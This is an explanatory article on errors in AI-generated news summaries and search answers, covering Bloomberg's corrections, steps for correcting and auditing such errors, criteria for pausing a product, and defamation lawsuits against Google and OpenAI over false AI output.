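Bloomberg is a good example of how little one can learn from a count of corrections. On 15 January 2025, it began adding three AI-written bullet points to new stories by its journalists, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg debuts GenAI news summaries*. By 29 March, it had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025).

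One of the errors appeared on 26 March, when Bloomberg broke the news that President Trump might announce car tariffs that day. The article was right, but the summary was wrong about when a broader set of tariffs would take effect. The Washington Times (2025) used a Google search to find at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication. One of these summaries gave the expected start of tariffs without attributing it. Another, on a story about the sale of steel mills, wrongly said that the United Steelworkers union opposed the mill owner's plans.

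Bloomberg replied that "currently 99 percent of A.I. summaries meet our editorial standards" (quoted in Siegler, 2025, *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem*). It added that it publishes thousands of articles a day and that its journalists can remove a summary before or after publication. This safeguard helps only if a journalist reads the summary and notices the mistake, and in these cases readers had already seen the summary.

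Bloomberg doesn't seem to have said how many summaries it published during those ten weeks, so outsiders can't calculate what percentage it corrected. If it published 1,000 on each of the 53 weekdays, its 36 corrections would cover 0.07% of them, but if 1% fell short of its standards, that would be about 530 summaries. The 36 corrected summaries would make up 1% of the total only if Bloomberg published about 3,600, or roughly 70 per weekday, which seems low for a company with thousands of articles a day.

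Such a gap can have innocent explanations. A clumsy summary can fall short of editorial standards without being false, and journalists may have removed some bad summaries before publication. Many faulty summaries may also have stayed online uncorrected. Bloomberg could have settled the question by publishing the number of summaries and explaining how it arrived at 99%.

Siegler, a technology writer and investor, asks why a publisher would display the summaries so prominently if they fail even 1% of the time. A publisher might answer that most summaries save readers time and many mistakes are small, but this is less convincing for a wrong tariff date, since Bloomberg's customers trade on such information. Bloomberg has since expanded its AI summaries, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg expands GenAI summary options on Terminal*, but no later error figures seem to be public.

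### What to do when an error turns up

Whoever handles the error should first save the published text, the source material, the filter's scores, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Without these records, it may be impossible to work out the cause. Saving them takes a minute if the software keeps a log.

1. *Withdraw or fix the item.* If the right fact is known, an editor can correct it at once. If it isn't, or if the item accuses somebody, take it down until someone has checked the whole text.
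2. *Publish a notice* on the same page.
3. *Look for other items with the same cause.*
4. *Tell everyone who republished the item.*
5. *Add the case to the filter's tests.*

#### Writing the notice

A notice should tell readers which statement was false and what is true. For the Harwick pool, it might read: "An earlier version of this summary said the Mill Lane pool would close in December. It will close in September. An AI tool wrote the summary."

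Many real notices are much vaguer. Tobitt reports that when several publications removed articles by the freelancer The Local had investigated, the non-profit Outrider told readers only that its article "did not meet Outrider's editorial standards". A reader can't tell from this whether to disbelieve one quotation or the entire article. The Journal of the Law Society of Scotland did better because its editor explained that the quotations were probably fabricated, and contacted the people quoted to apologise. If the error was an accusation, the notice should withdraw it clearly without repeating more of it than necessary.

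#### Finding related errors

Finding one error often leads editors to others. Business Insider learned that a freelancer had lied about their identity in two essays, searched its site for similar cases, and eventually removed 38. At CNET, one faulty story led to an audit and 41 corrections. A search may also find no further errors. After a reader noticed that a New York Times book review resembled one in the Guardian, the reviewer admitted using an AI tool that had inserted Guardian material. The Times reported no problems in the reviewer's earlier pieces for the paper.

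After finding an error in AI-generated text, a publisher needs to search for other affected articles by whatever caused the error, such as a change of instructions or a bad data feed, rather than by name as an editor could with a freelancer. If a summary of a crime story leaves out that the police released a man without charge, the publisher should check every crime summary the tool has written since its last change, because the same omission could harm somebody else. For small errors in match reports, it could check a sample first.

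#### Telling partners and testing the filter

A publisher needs to know who receives its text, including other newspapers, apps and notification services. The summer reading list with invented books ran in a "handful" of American newspapers, and its supplier, King Features, had to contact each of them. The Chicago Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition but couldn't remove it from the printed one. A correction should also go out the same way the error did, so a false phone alert needs a second alert to correct it.

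The publisher then adds the faulty draft and its source to a permanent set of test cases that the filter has to flag. It helps to add a few reworded versions, so that the filter doesn't learn only one sentence, and some similar true sentences, so that the fix doesn't cause many new false alarms. The publisher should rerun the whole set whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the threshold.

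Correcting one answer does little to prevent the error from recurring if a model writes a new answer for each request. In a German case about Google's AI Overviews, two companies sent Google a formal legal warning about false answers. A later search, on 10 February 2026, still returned an answer similar in substance, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The company behind such a product should block answers on the subject, test many wordings of the question, and restore the answers only when the false claim has stopped appearing.

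### When to pause a product

Some problems are serious enough to stop a product while the publisher investigates. No research seems to have established the best criteria, but these are reasonable signs:

- The product has published a serious false accusation or dangerous advice, and nobody can explain how it got through.
- The same kind of error has returned after a fix.
- Staff are finding errors faster than they can correct them.
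- The model or its source material has changed, and nobody has rerun the tests.
- An audit has found more errors than the publisher agreed in advance to accept.

The error limit for an audit has to allow for chance. If a publisher accepts errors in 1% of published items, a sample of 300 would contain about three faulty items at that rate, and four or five would not be surprising. Seven or more would occur only about 3% of the time, so seven is a sensible point at which to pause. A single error about a named person's criminal record may also justify a pause.

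The publisher should also decide in advance who can order the pause, since Apple took more than a month to suspend its news summaries. It should set a condition for restarting, too. CNET said it would resume using its AI tool "when we feel confident" that the tool and its editors would prevent errors. A testable condition, such as 300 error-free items in a new audit, would depend less on the publisher's optimism.

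### Who answers for a false statement

A false statement that damages someone's reputation may lead to a defamation claim. In the United States, the person suing must show that the statement was false and defamatory, reached someone else, and caused damage, and that the defendant was at fault. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* explains that these rules assume a human speaker, so courts have to decide which company counts as the publisher of an AI system's words. Section 230, a US law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not cover text from a company's own AI.

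No court seems to have ruled yet on a news publisher sued over an AI-written article. A newspaper that prints such an article under its own name would probably struggle to argue that the words were someone else's. The known cases are against companies that run the models, but they deal with two defences publishers might also try: that a disclaimer warned readers, and that readers could have checked the sources.

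#### Disclaimers and links

OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in 2025, partly because of its warnings. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal document. He had received fictional answers from it before and had seen several disclaimers, and it had responded that it couldn't provide what he wanted. The court decided that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as fact.

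Google relied on that decision in *Keene v. Google*, but a federal judge in Illinois found the situation very different. James Keene, an author and former FBI informant, sued over AI Overviews that falsely said he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the claim to proceed on three of the four overviews, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). He reasoned that someone who searches Google for "Jimmy Keene net worth" is looking for facts, unlike a journalist who asks a chatbot to produce a piece of work.

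Google also argued that the overviews linked to a Wikipedia page, where users could have seen that the statements were false. The judge answered that citations make an overview look like a summary of verifiable facts, so readers have less reason to look further. He didn't decide whether Google's usual disclaimer would have helped, because the two sides disagree about whether it appeared. The ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't find Google liable.

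The Munich Regional Court went further in June 2026, when it ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two local publishing companies. Google's AI overviews had linked the companies to scams and subscription traps, apparently because the AI had confused them with other businesses. Moody (2026) explains in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* that the court held Google directly responsible because an overview is its own content and not a list of search results. Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that the judges also rejected the argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. They ordered Google to pay 80% of the legal costs. The injunction is temporary, and Google said it would appeal.

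These decisions come from different legal systems, and two are preliminary, but they suggest that a warning is most useful as a defense when the reader clearly knew the output was unreliable. That is hard to argue for a summary on a news site, where readers expect accurate facts.

#### What the company knew

How a publisher responds to a complaint may matter in court. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Keene has to meet this standard, so his amended complaint of 14 October 2026 concentrates on what he told Google, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). He alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 but that false overviews continued until at least late September 2026, including one that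 called him a gun dealer. No court has tested these allegations, and Google had not responded to the new complaint by mid-October.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over output from its former chatbot Bard that allegedly accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. He makes the unusual claim that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and his evidence includes the chatbot's own statements. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this as a theory for proving actual malice.

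Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's defamation suit against Google on 24 July 2026. She called the theory "sensational" but said it was too early to rule out that an AI tool could understand its own programming, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She left the new legal questions for later. The chatbot's account of its own design looks like weak evidence, because a chatbot that invents crimes can also invent that account. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a similar complaint and dropped that case.

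#### Other pending cases

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. Former customers had told the company that they cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general. The government had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court, but did not address whether Google is liable (Reason, 2026).

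The musician Ashley MacIsaac filed a $1.5 million claim in Ontario in February 2026. He alleges that an AI Overview confused him with someone who has the same surname and falsely said he had been convicted of sexual offences. According to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, MacIsaac says he found out only after a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts. No court has tested his claim.
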